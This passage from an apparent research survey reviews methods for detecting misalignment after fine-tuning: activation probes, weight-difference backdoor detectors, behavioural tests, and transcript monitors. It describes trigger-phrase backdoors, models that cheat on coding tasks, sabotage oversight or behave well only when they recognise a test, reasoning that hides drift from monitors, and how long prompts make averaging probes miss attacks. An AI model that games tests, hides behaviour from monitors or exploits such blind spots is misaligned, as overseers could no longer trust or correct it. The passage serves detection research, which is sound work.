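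### A monitor with seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues measured drift in seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with LoRA, which adds small matrices to frozen weights. For each model, they fitted a formula that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drift readings. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

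They fitted the formulas on four datasets: insecure code, harmful requests mixed with benign ones, bad medical advice and ordinary mathematics. They then tested the monitor on three others: number sequences with negative associations, risky financial advice and subtly false professional advice. This gave 468 test checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The best version of the monitor missed 4 of the dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

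| What the monitor used | Misses | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, with a random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, with a linear formula | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| The seven main directions of movement in the data | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Total distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
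| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Overall size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

Detection depended on choosing relevant traits. The random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used random directions. But the measurements of the seven relevant traits overlap. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone gave the same alarms as the full set, and honesty alone missed only 2.8%. A fall in the "honesty" reading therefore doesn't show that the model has become dishonest in particular.

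The behavioural labels limit what we can conclude from these figures. Nghiem and colleagues labelled each checkpoint by asking it 72 questions and having GPT-4o grade the answers. If all 72 answers could be graded, a checkpoint counted as dangerous when at least five were misaligned. This test is noisy, since a model that gives misaligned answers 10% of the time would still pass as safe about 14% of the time.

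The monitor was trained on the same kind of labels, taken from 624 other checkpoints. A "miss" therefore means that the monitor's reading differed from the result of a test of the model's outputs, so the experiment can't show that activations contain information the answers don't. It does show that reading activations can replace most of the testing and takes much less computation. Each reading needs one pass over 115 short prompts, while the behavioural test needs 72 full answers and 144 calls to the grader.

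The comparison also omits an output-based method that takes little compute, since none of the alternatives compared the old and new models' output probabilities on the same prompts.

The monitor also needed enough dangerous examples in its calibration data. All the dangerous test runs used bad advice of some kind, and the calibration data included bad medical advice. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical advice out of calibration and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. Dangerous examples on a different topic can also help. In another test, the calibration data contained no advice but included stories endorsing reckless sports, and the miss rate on advice was 7.6%. Without the sports stories, it rose to 68%.

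### Harmless fine-tuning as a control

Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a monitor that seems to detect harm may be detecting only training. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each prompt in the reckless-sports dataset. They fine-tuned each model separately on the original answers and on the safety-conscious ones, using the same prompts and training settings.

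The dangerous versions gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, while the harmless versions did so at most 0.5% of the time. Yet the harmless training moved the readings 72% as far as the dangerous training did in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. The pattern of drift across the seven traits distinguished dangerous versions from harmless ones well, but the size of the drift did not. The monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

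This is the strongest evidence in the study that the readings respond to harmful content, because the prompts and training method can no longer explain the difference. The labels are still based on behaviour.

### Failures outside the calibrated setting

The monitor worked much worse when the type of training or the model changed. Nghiem and colleagues first applied it to *full fine-tuning*, which updates all of a model's weights. It still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.93) but missed 21.7% of the dangerous ones. Full fine-tuning moved the activations most of the way within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA, and the monitor underestimated the accompanying misalignment. A lower threshold would have cut misses to 8.9%, but the researchers needed behavioural labels from the new runs to find that threshold.

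Results on larger models varied. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, while a linear formula missed 34.5%. After recalibration on labelled runs of the larger model, the random forest missed 16.4%. On Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, it missed none without recalibration. A user couldn't tell which result to expect on a new model without testing that model's answers.

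The monitor also missed every dangerous checkpoint when the model was already misaligned at the start. It measures movement from the starting point, so a model that starts bad and stays bad can appear stable. Recalibration didn't solve the problem, because with the danger threshold set at 10%, the monitor then flagged every checkpoint, safe or not. Asking the model questions and counting its bad answers doesn't require an aligned starting point.

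Even small changes to the method can require recalibration. When Nghiem and colleagues had another model reword the system prompts that define the traits, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8% at the same threshold, although the AUROC barely changed.

### Early warning

A white-box monitor would be more valuable if activations changed before behaviour did. In 16 of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised its first alarm at the same checkpoint where the behavioural test crossed 6%. The alarm came earlier in four runs and later in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints 10 steps apart.

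This monitor gave no consistent advance warning, but that doesn't rule out earlier internal changes. The researchers trained it to estimate the current rate of misaligned answers, so a good estimate should cross the threshold at about the same time as the rate does.

Wang and colleagues have better evidence for early warning. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o behave in misaligned ways, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed that behaviour.

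Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad data. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Activation of the model's "toxic persona" feature had already risen at 5% bad data, when its answers still scored zero for misalignment.

The feature detected a change that this behavioural test missed, but a better test might have caught it. The 44 questions tested for general malice, and a tester who asked many health questions might have noticed the wrong advice. In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored zero on the main test while the feature's activation rose, but other tests of its outputs found more deception and sabotage of oversight. To learn whether a problem appears first in activations or in answers, researchers would need to measure both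 on the same models at several doses of harmful training data.

### CANARY and the 1% claim

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) makes the boldest claim for internal access. It reports that activations reveal harmful fine-tuning when only 1% of the examples are harmful, while no method based on outputs works below 7.5%.

CANARY needs the original model, the fine-tuned model and 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts. For each prompt x, it subtracts the old activations at one layer from the new ones and computes

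S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(h_new(x) − h_old(x))))‖².

Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder of a sparse autoencoder, and the mask removes features that mostly track writing style. A high average score suggests harmful fine-tuning.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into the training data of a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The AUROC for detecting this from inside the model was 1.000 at every share tested, from 1% to 20%. Fine-tuning on harmless legal text or random tokens left the detection score no different from a clean model's. The AUROC was lower, at about 0.82, for one of three other small models, and 0.82 to 0.86 for the first model when it was fine-tuned with a very small LoRA adapter.

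The comparison with outputs is much less convincing. Parekh exaggerated the difference between the two models' output probabilities, generated answers to 30 prompts, and counted a detection only if more than 5% of the answers (at least two) were harmful. If a model gave harmful answers 3% of the time under these conditions, about three in four such tests would miss it. More prompts would have made the output test stronger.

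In a separate test on single prompts, CANARY scored 0.96, and so did a simple measure of how far the two models' output probabilities differed, which needs only partial access to the models. Parekh compared the two methods only on single prompts, so the claim that outputs can't reveal a 1% share hasn't been tested with the output-probability measure, the most obvious way to challenge it.

The gap in scores between contaminated and clean models also grew little as the harmful share rose, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% to 3.67 at 20%. A measure of harm should grow more than this when the harmful data increases twentyfold, so the detector may have picked up something else that the contaminated runs had in common.

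Parekh also gives a formula for the smallest detectable share:

r* = z·σ·√2 / c,

where z depends on the AUROC required, σ is the normal variation in the score, and c is how much the score rises per unit of harmful share. Parekh puts the limit for the main model at 0.3%. With the published values of σ = 0.59 and c = 25, however, a share of 0.3% corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.54. An AUROC of 0.95 would need a share of about 5.5%. The formula therefore doesn't support the 1% result.

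### The fine-tuning method and the direction of drift

The direction in which activations move can depend on the fine-tuning method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same insecure code, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. The LoRA version gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the fully fine-tuned version.

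The researchers measured drift along a direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. LoRA moved the activations towards the misaligned end (a cosine of +0.11 between the drift and the direction), and full fine-tuning moved them away from it (−0.10). But these measurements came from the same answers used to define the direction. On a separate set of answers, LoRA also moved the activations away from the misaligned end, though still less than full fine-tuning did.

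Nghiem and colleagues found that training on bad advice moved their smaller models in nearly the same direction whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning. This is compatible with Drake and Eberstadt's result, because bad advice made models misaligned under both methods. Insecure code had almost no broad effect on Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned model, so there was less reason to expect its activations to move towards misalignment.

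A monitor therefore can't treat zero as the boundary between safe and dangerous drift. It needs a matched control, which in this experiment was the same model trained by the same method on secure code. Nadaf's results also support this. The first training step on ordinary chat pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did, so a fixed threshold would have flagged the harmless chat first. Nadaf found a difference between intentions only when comparing insecure code with identical code presented as educational.

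An alarm can be hard to interpret even with a matched control. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's five LoRA runs, the model gave misaligned answers 0.12% of the time, the same as its control, but its activations had moved more than three times as far towards the misaligned end as the control's. The shift could be a warning of behaviour that the test questions did not elicit, or a false alarm.

### Detection from weight differences

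When a monitor compares old and new weights, the overall size of the change is a poor guide, as it missed half of the dangerous checkpoints in Nghiem and colleagues' tests. Its structure can be more useful. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the difference between two weight matrices into simple parts:

W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. The first few parts often correspond to behaviours that the model learned in fine-tuning. The monitor then checks whether the activations line up with those directions when the model is running. On models with a *backdoor*, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger activates, this stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

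The method in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares a new weight change with reference changes from known harmful and harmless fine-tuning. Its AUROC ranged from 0.911 to 1.000 in four settings. In one of them, the prompts, their order and the training configuration were the same, and the only difference was whether the model learned to comply with harmful requests or refuse them. On backdoors, which the references didn't include, the AUROC was 0.232, worse than guessing. Adding backdoored references raised it to 0.721. Like the seven-trait monitor, this method needs examples of the kind of harm it is meant to find.

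*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) made the most direct comparison between weights and outputs. Bulut fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter model so that whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase, the code it wrote sent web requests to the wrong address. A script summarised the weight changes on one page by listing the words they affected most. A language model then read the page and a description of what the update was supposed to do, and judged whether the update also did something suspicious.

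The output method was simpler. It ran the old and new models on six example tasks and listed the tokens that were more likely under the new model than the old one. The same language model read this list instead.

| Fine-tuning method | Backdoors found from weights | Backdoors found from output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| LoRA | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |

The difference for full fine-tuning could be due to chance, but the difference for LoRA is too large to be. The weight method also raised false alarms on 7 of 320 clean updates and missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address.

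Neither method requires the tester to know the secret phrase. Backdoor training apparently made the wrong address slightly more likely even on ordinary tasks. The increase was too small to change the code the model wrote, but it was visible in the probabilities. A tester who saw only the finished code would probably have found nothing. Partial access and a trusted copy of the old model were enough to find most of these backdoors, although Bulut didn't test an attacker trying to evade either method.

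## One experiment that measured the same models from outside and inside

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured the answers and activations of the same models, fine-tuned on several doses of harmful data. In one model, reasoning before answering kept most of the drift out of the answers, although the activations had clearly moved. With reasoning switched off, the answers showed the drift too.

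### Models, doses and questions

The two models were Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned a copy of each on 6,000 medical questions with correct answers, then trained other copies on the same questions with the same settings, but with between 1% and 100% of the correct answers replaced by subtly harmful ones. The copy of each model trained only on correct answers is the matched control.

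The main test measured self-interest by checking whether a model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need. It had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and every model answered all 180 prompts twice. Another language model sorted the answers. Only declining counted as aligned, so hedged answers counted as not aligned. Drift is the difference, in percentage points, between a model's share of aligned answers and the control's. A second set of 30 questions tested whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and a third test used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark.

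Kaplan chose the first two topics after a trial run on seven dispositions. In that run, self-interest answers became about 18 points less aligned, but the overall score didn't change measurably. An average over many dispositions can hide drift in one of them, much as a general test on activations can miss a small shift in one direction. The main experiment used newly written questions to avoid testing the hypothesis on the data that had suggested it.

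For the internal measurements, Kaplan ran Nghiem and colleagues' published code on the same models. The code measured the seven traits from their study at one intermediate layer, using their 115 neutral prompts, with reasoning turned off.

### Drift at each dose

The table gives the results for Qwen and measures drift as the fall in aligned self-interest answers. For the internal reading, 100% is the distance between the control and the model trained only on harmful answers. The last two columns come from 240 medical questions that weren't in the training data.

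| Harmful share | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | 49% | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 71% | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 94% | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 100% | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, drift was too small to detect at every dose up to 75% and became detectable only at 90%. Scores from a second scorer, which graded answers from 1 to 7, also showed no drift at 75%, but 97% of the control's answers already had the top grade, which left little room for small differences to show. With reasoning off, the same weights at 75% showed 30.4 points of drift, and the internal reading had moved by 71% of its full shift.

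In the first run, the drift with reasoning off had also reached 71% of its final size at that dose. In two later runs, Kaplan got drifts of 20.9 and 22.9 points, or 53% and 59% of each run's drift at 100% harmful. The internal reading and the behaviour therefore rise together, but less closely than the first run suggests. They matched less well on Llama, where at 75% harmful the internal reading had made 94% of its full move, while the drift in behaviour, 18.6 points, was only 61% of its final size.

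When 25% of the training data was harmful, the 4.7 points of drift could have been chance. So could the move in the power-seeking reading, since two training runs on identical data differed by 16% on it. Two other measurements showed the change more clearly. With reasoning off, about 19 of the 240 medical answers were harmful, against none for the control. Inside the model, the harmlessness reading had made 54% of its full move, while the two identical runs differed by only 2% on that trait. This reading had already moved 23% when 7.5% of the data was harmful. That may be a real early warning, but one pair of runs is weak evidence of how much the reading varies by chance. Kaplan reports no medical answers with reasoning off at that level, so it is unknown whether the outputs would have given the same warning.

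### The effect of correct advice

Qwen's power-seeking reading also shifted in the control, which was trained on sound medical advice and saw no harmful answers. This shift was roughly twice the additional shift caused by harmful answers, so about two-thirds of the total movement away from the original model had nothing to do with harmful content. The control's self-interest answers were no less aligned than the original model's. A monitor without a matched control could easily have raised a false alarm about power-seeking. Kaplan concludes that the internal readings are sensitive but not specific.

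Such an alarm would have been wrong about power-seeking, but it might still have been useful because it would have flagged a model that had become less safe in another way. With reasoning off, the Qwen control's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the original Qwen's, and the Llama control's was 19 points lower than the original Llama's. These comparisons were not planned, but they agree with earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

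The result also doesn't refute the monitor of Nghiem and colleagues, which used the pattern across all seven traits to distinguish dangerous fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. Kaplan used the readings for individual traits and did not test that monitor's alarm.

Internal readings of two models trained on the same harmful data with different random seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, while using different test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%. Error bars that account only for the choice of prompts therefore make an internal reading look far more precise than it is.

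Qwen also left more replies unfinished after fine-tuning. The original model almost never used up its 8,000-token limit before answering. In one experiment, the control did so at least once on 30% of prompts, and the fully harmful model did so on 40%. Counting unfinished replies could show that fine-tuning had changed the model, but not whether it had made the model worse.

### The smallest drift a test can detect

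Because every model answered each prompt twice, Kaplan could compare each model with itself. The true difference in this *null test* is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two sets of self-interest answers typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance.

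This noise determines the minimum detectable drift. A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the measured drift is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift is 2.8 standard errors, the test misses it only when noise lowers the measurement by more than 0.84 standard errors. That happens 20% of the time, so the test has 80% power to detect a drift of this size.

For Qwen with reasoning on, the minimum detectable drift on the self-interest questions was about 3 points. With reasoning off, and for Llama, answers varied more and the minimum was between 6.5 and 11 points. The test was much less sensitive on the harmful requests, where the minimum was 11 to 23 points. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better scorer would hardly help, because the scorer accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons,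 and the models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on many published rates of misalignment, which are often below 1%. Suppose the rate rises from p₁ = 0.4% to p₂ = 0.9%. The number of independent replies needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

or 7.84 × 0.0129 / 0.000025, which is about 4,000. That many replies would include about 16 misaligned ones before the change and 36 after it. With 400 replies, the expected numbers would be about two and four, a gap that chance produces all the time.

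In practice, a test needs more replies than this, because replies to paraphrases of one question resemble each other. In Kaplan's data, this similarity multiplied the variance by up to three, so a test that needed 4,000 replies would need up to 12,000. Studies that sample many replies to the eight questions selected by Betley and colleagues have an even bigger problem, because they have only eight independent cases from which to generalise to other questions. It is more efficient to write questions that the original model doesn't already answer almost perfectly, so that a change is easier to detect.

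Kaplan had developed this error analysis in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which studied cheaper ways of running a model. Storing one model's weights at 4 bits instead of 16 left the quality of its answers unchanged to within 0.3 points on a 7-point scale. Storing them at 3 bits lowered it by 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. A provider might make either change without telling customers, and 220 prompts were enough to measure the loss in quality from outputs alone.

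The earlier paper also shows why a customer can't just check whether the text of the answers is the same. With random sampling turned off, the same unmodified model gave different text on two machines after a few hundred tokens because the machines added numbers in a different order, so an exact comparison would have raised a false alarm.

### Short reasoning and meaningless filler

To find out how much reasoning it takes to hide the drift, Kaplan cut Qwen's reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and had it answer from there. A separate experiment replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either dots or the sentence "Let me think about this carefully before answering", repeated over and over. The table shows the drift in self-interest, with two figures where both experiments measured the same condition.

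| Before the answer | Drift at 75% harmful | Drift at 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.9; 22.9 | 39.8; 38.5 |
| Repeated dots | 14.9 | 30.8 |
| Repeated sentence | 14.7 | 27.8 |
| 256 tokens of reasoning | 4.7; 4.7 | 20.4; 17.5 |
| 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 1.7 | 15.6 |
| 4,096 tokens of reasoning | 4.4 | 16.9 |

A few sentences of reasoning, usually unfinished, hid about four-fifths of the drift in the 75% harmful condition. Filler seemed to hide a little under half as much as real reasoning, but the evidence is weaker because the difference between filler and no reasoning was clearly more than chance in only one of four comparisons. An earlier attempt with meaningful filler failed because the answers followed the filler's topic. For example, after a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, most answers were about the trip.

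The 4.4 points that remained at 4,096 tokens were detectable, unlike the 1.2 points in the main experiment, where Kaplan had discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. The longest reasoning seems to go with more drift, so discarding those replies probably hid some of it. A tester who kept them might have detected a little of the drift even with reasoning on.

Kaplan offers three explanations, which may all be partly true. One is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Any reasoning phase, even a row of dots, would then move the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Another is that reasoning lets the original safety training affect the answer again, which would explain why real reasoning works better than dots. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would help distinguish these two, since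 the hiding should disappear if the first is right.

The remaining explanation is a ceiling effect. Reasoning made every model more aligned, including the control, and differences shrink as scores approach 100%. With reasoning off, the 75% dose lowered the share of aligned answers from 87.8% to 57.4%, which cut the odds of an aligned answer by a factor of 5.3. With reasoning on, the control gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time. As a rough estimate, cutting the odds by the same factor would lower that to 84%, a drift of about 12 points, but Kaplan measured 1.2. A ceiling effect could therefore explain much of the difference between the two settings, but not why drift nearly disappeared with reasoning on.

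### Settings in place of internal access

A tester who ran the 75% model only in its default configuration would have passed it. Reading the activations would have revealed the change, but asking the same questions with reasoning off would have revealed it too, and that only requires changing a setting. Kaplan writes that a tester without access to the internals "can recover much of what the internal readings show" this way.

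Comparing the shifting activations with the steady answers also overstates the advantage of looking inside, because Kaplan took the internal readings on the prompt alone, with reasoning off, while the steady answers came with reasoning on. When the answers were also produced with reasoning off, they largely agreed with the internal readings. Kaplan took no internal readings during or after the reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the activations behind the well-behaved answers were still those of a drifted model. It also didn't measure output probabilities, which require less access than activations and might have revealed the drift with reasoning on.

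Switching reasoning off works only if the provider offers that setting and the tester thinks of using it. Reasoning was the setting that mattered here, but a different setting could matter in another model. For a customer who always leaves reasoning on, the 75% model may be about as safe as the control on these questions. The drift matters once someone shortens the reasoning to save money, or an unusual input cuts it short.

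Two earlier studies also found that misalignment can depend on how testers run a model. Kaplan reports that in one of them, *Thought Crime* (2025), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a larger model than Qwen3.5-9B, on similar medical advice with reasoning off, then tested it with reasoning on. Misaligned answers still appeared, often after reasoning that read like a harmless justification and that a monitor missed. This agrees with Kaplan's result for 100% harmful data. But Chua and colleagues trained only on fully correct and fully harmful data and didn't test the same model with reasoning off, so they couldn't have seen drift that reasoning hides at intermediate doses of harmful data. They also found much weaker effects in an 8-billion-parameter model than in Qwen3-32B, so a large model might hide less than Qwen3.5-9B did.

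*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training and became broadly misaligned. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Here too, the remedy was to test the model differently rather than to look inside it. In 40% to 80% of the model's misaligned responses, misaligned reasoning came before an aligned final answer, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught many of them.

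Reading the reasoning would have helped much less with Qwen. At 75% harmful, its reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. At 100%, 57 of 335 replies had a misaligned answer or misaligned reasoning, but only five of those had misaligned reasoning and an aligned answer. These counts are rough because the scorer had been checked on answers but not on reasoning.

These results come from two small models and from drift that Kaplan induced deliberately, in chat. Most doses had only one training run, and the comparisons with reasoning on used different servers, which alone could shift a reading by up to 3 points. Risky financial advice produced 41 points of drift in Llama but only 6 in Qwen with reasoning on, and the smaller effect was indistinguishable from noise once Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. One author designed the study and used AI models to help write the code,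 analysis and paper. No other group has repeated it yet.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any behavioural test with recognisable questions, with reasoning on or off. Kaplan's questions were recognisable. Two AI judges rated how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user, and the average rating was 6 out of 7.

Recognizing that they were being tested doesn't seem to have shaped the models' main results. Across the 30 self-interest questions, answers to those that looked more like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. The questions also looked just as much like tests with reasoning off, when the drift was plain. Recognition could still have been one way reasoning hid the drift, but the original Qwen and all the medical fine-tunes mentioned being tested in response to only 11% to 15% of prompts.

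Kaplan also points to an experiment in which the unmodified Qwen had 100 harmful medical exchanges in its prompt. Its output mentioned being tested for 75% of prompts, more than in any other condition, and it showed no drift. The lack of drift is only weakly reassuring, because a model that suppresses bad behaviour whenever it classifies a prompt as a likely test would produce the same result.

Counting only the replies in which a model says it is being tested probably misses most of the cases where it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that activations in six open models separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of recognizing a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 likewise describes that model's awareness of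 being tested as significant and "not always verbalized".

Asking a model directly reveals more. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and was highest for the newest model from each of three companies. But a model might lie, and the question might make it suspect a test when it otherwise wouldn't have. Li and colleagues call this the strongest argument for adding white-box methods, which don't require asking the model anything.

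White-box methods have their own difficulties. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reworded prompts until models did worse than chance at saying whether the prompts were tests. Probes on the activations still scored above 0.98, but earlier work cited in the paper found that such probes can respond mainly to the format of benchmark questions. Across the Qwen3 models in the study, reasoning made no significant difference to how well a model recognised tests. This is some evidence against the idea that reasoning hid the drift by helping Qwen spot the test.

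Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment.

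Testers can add such a line from outside, but they can't remove a suspicion that the model already has. Internal access may let them do that. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, which Kaplan describes, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its activations during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. Heidari and colleagues reused this method and built the direction for the adjustments from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator.

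This is the only method in this section that makes the outputs more informative for a tester, because it changes the activations as well as reading them. Its success is easiest to judge when researchers have trained the difference in behaviour themselves and know what the model does with real users. With an unfamiliar model, a tester may not know whether the adjustment removed the model's suspicion or just disrupted the model. When Heidari and colleagues made strong adjustments to Qwen3-32B, it sometimes returned empty answers.

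Measuring test recognition from inside the model doesn't establish its effect on behaviour either. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

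The alternative is to make tests harder to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, uses real conversations with identifying details removed to simulate how a new model would behave in use. This needs no activations, but it needs recent conversations, which the provider has and most outside testers lack. Kaplan names two possible defences against a model that hides its drift on purpose, questions drawn from real use and readings from inside the model, but tested neither against such a model.

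## Activations compared with transcripts during use

Comparing two versions of a model on chosen questions can't show how either one behaves with real users, so operators also monitor their models during use. The usual tool is a *transcript monitor*, a second language model that reads what the first one wrote and did and judges whether anything went wrong. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), operators of AI agents typically have one frontier model review another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The alternative is a live probe, which scores the model's activations as the model computes them.

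A transcript monitor doesn't need access to the model's internals, but the provider may still have a better one than the customer, because some providers show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors with access to the model's reasoning outperformed monitors given only its actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

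Developers built both tools mainly to catch single bad acts, such as helping with a cyberattack. Drift is a change in how often such acts happen, or in the model's general manner. A monitor for single acts detects drift only if someone stores its scores and compares them with those from a reference period.

### Cost and accuracy

A transcript monitor has to process every token it judges. If it is about as capable as the model it watches, it can double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe starts from activations that the model has already computed. The simplest kind multiplies the activation vector x_j of each token by a learned list of weights w and averages over all n tokens:

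score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·x_n)/n.

Scoring a layer with 4,000 activations takes 4,000 multiplications per token, while running a model with 10 billion parameters takes about 10 billion. The score is also ready before the model writes its next token. A transcript monitor has to wait for some text and then process it, so it either delays the reply or raises its alarm afterwards.

Google's researchers tested probes on prompts that asked Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with three Gemini models that read the same prompts. Their weighted error rate counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The error was 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor, 2.6% for the probe they selected for further tests, and 6.2% for a probe that used simple averaging.

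Combining the two worked better still, with the probe classifying the clear cases and the language model handling the rest. When the probe sent 8% of prompts to the language model, the error was lower than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Such a combination can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

It makes sense that the probe and the language model were about equally accurate, because both have the text, and whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack depends on the text. As with data drift in a frozen model, using the activations can reduce the computation needed to get the answer but can't add evidence.

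### When a probe's own inputs drift

A probe learns from examples, so data drift can break it, as it can break an X-ray model. Google's researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, mostly code. The table also covers multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

| Monitor | Missed attacks, very long prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed attacks, several turns | False alarms, several turns |
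|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 20% |
| Probe, average over all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 8% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 82% | 21% | 10% |
| Selected probe | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 11% |

Averaging scores over all tokens dilutes an attack in a long prompt. If the 50 tokens of an attack score +10 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is +1.75 in a 200-token prompt but −0.999 in a 900,000-token prompt, almost the same as for harmless code. Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this but makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will set off an alarm about 59% of the time. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a single odd token has less effect.

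An operator could easily overlook the averaging probe's failure because the probe raised so few alarms. If users began pasting whole code repositories into their prompts, the probe would miss nearly every attack in them, and the low alarm rate would look reassuring. A KS test on prompt length would detect the change in inputs even though the probe couldn't. Training a probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

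### From single acts to their rate

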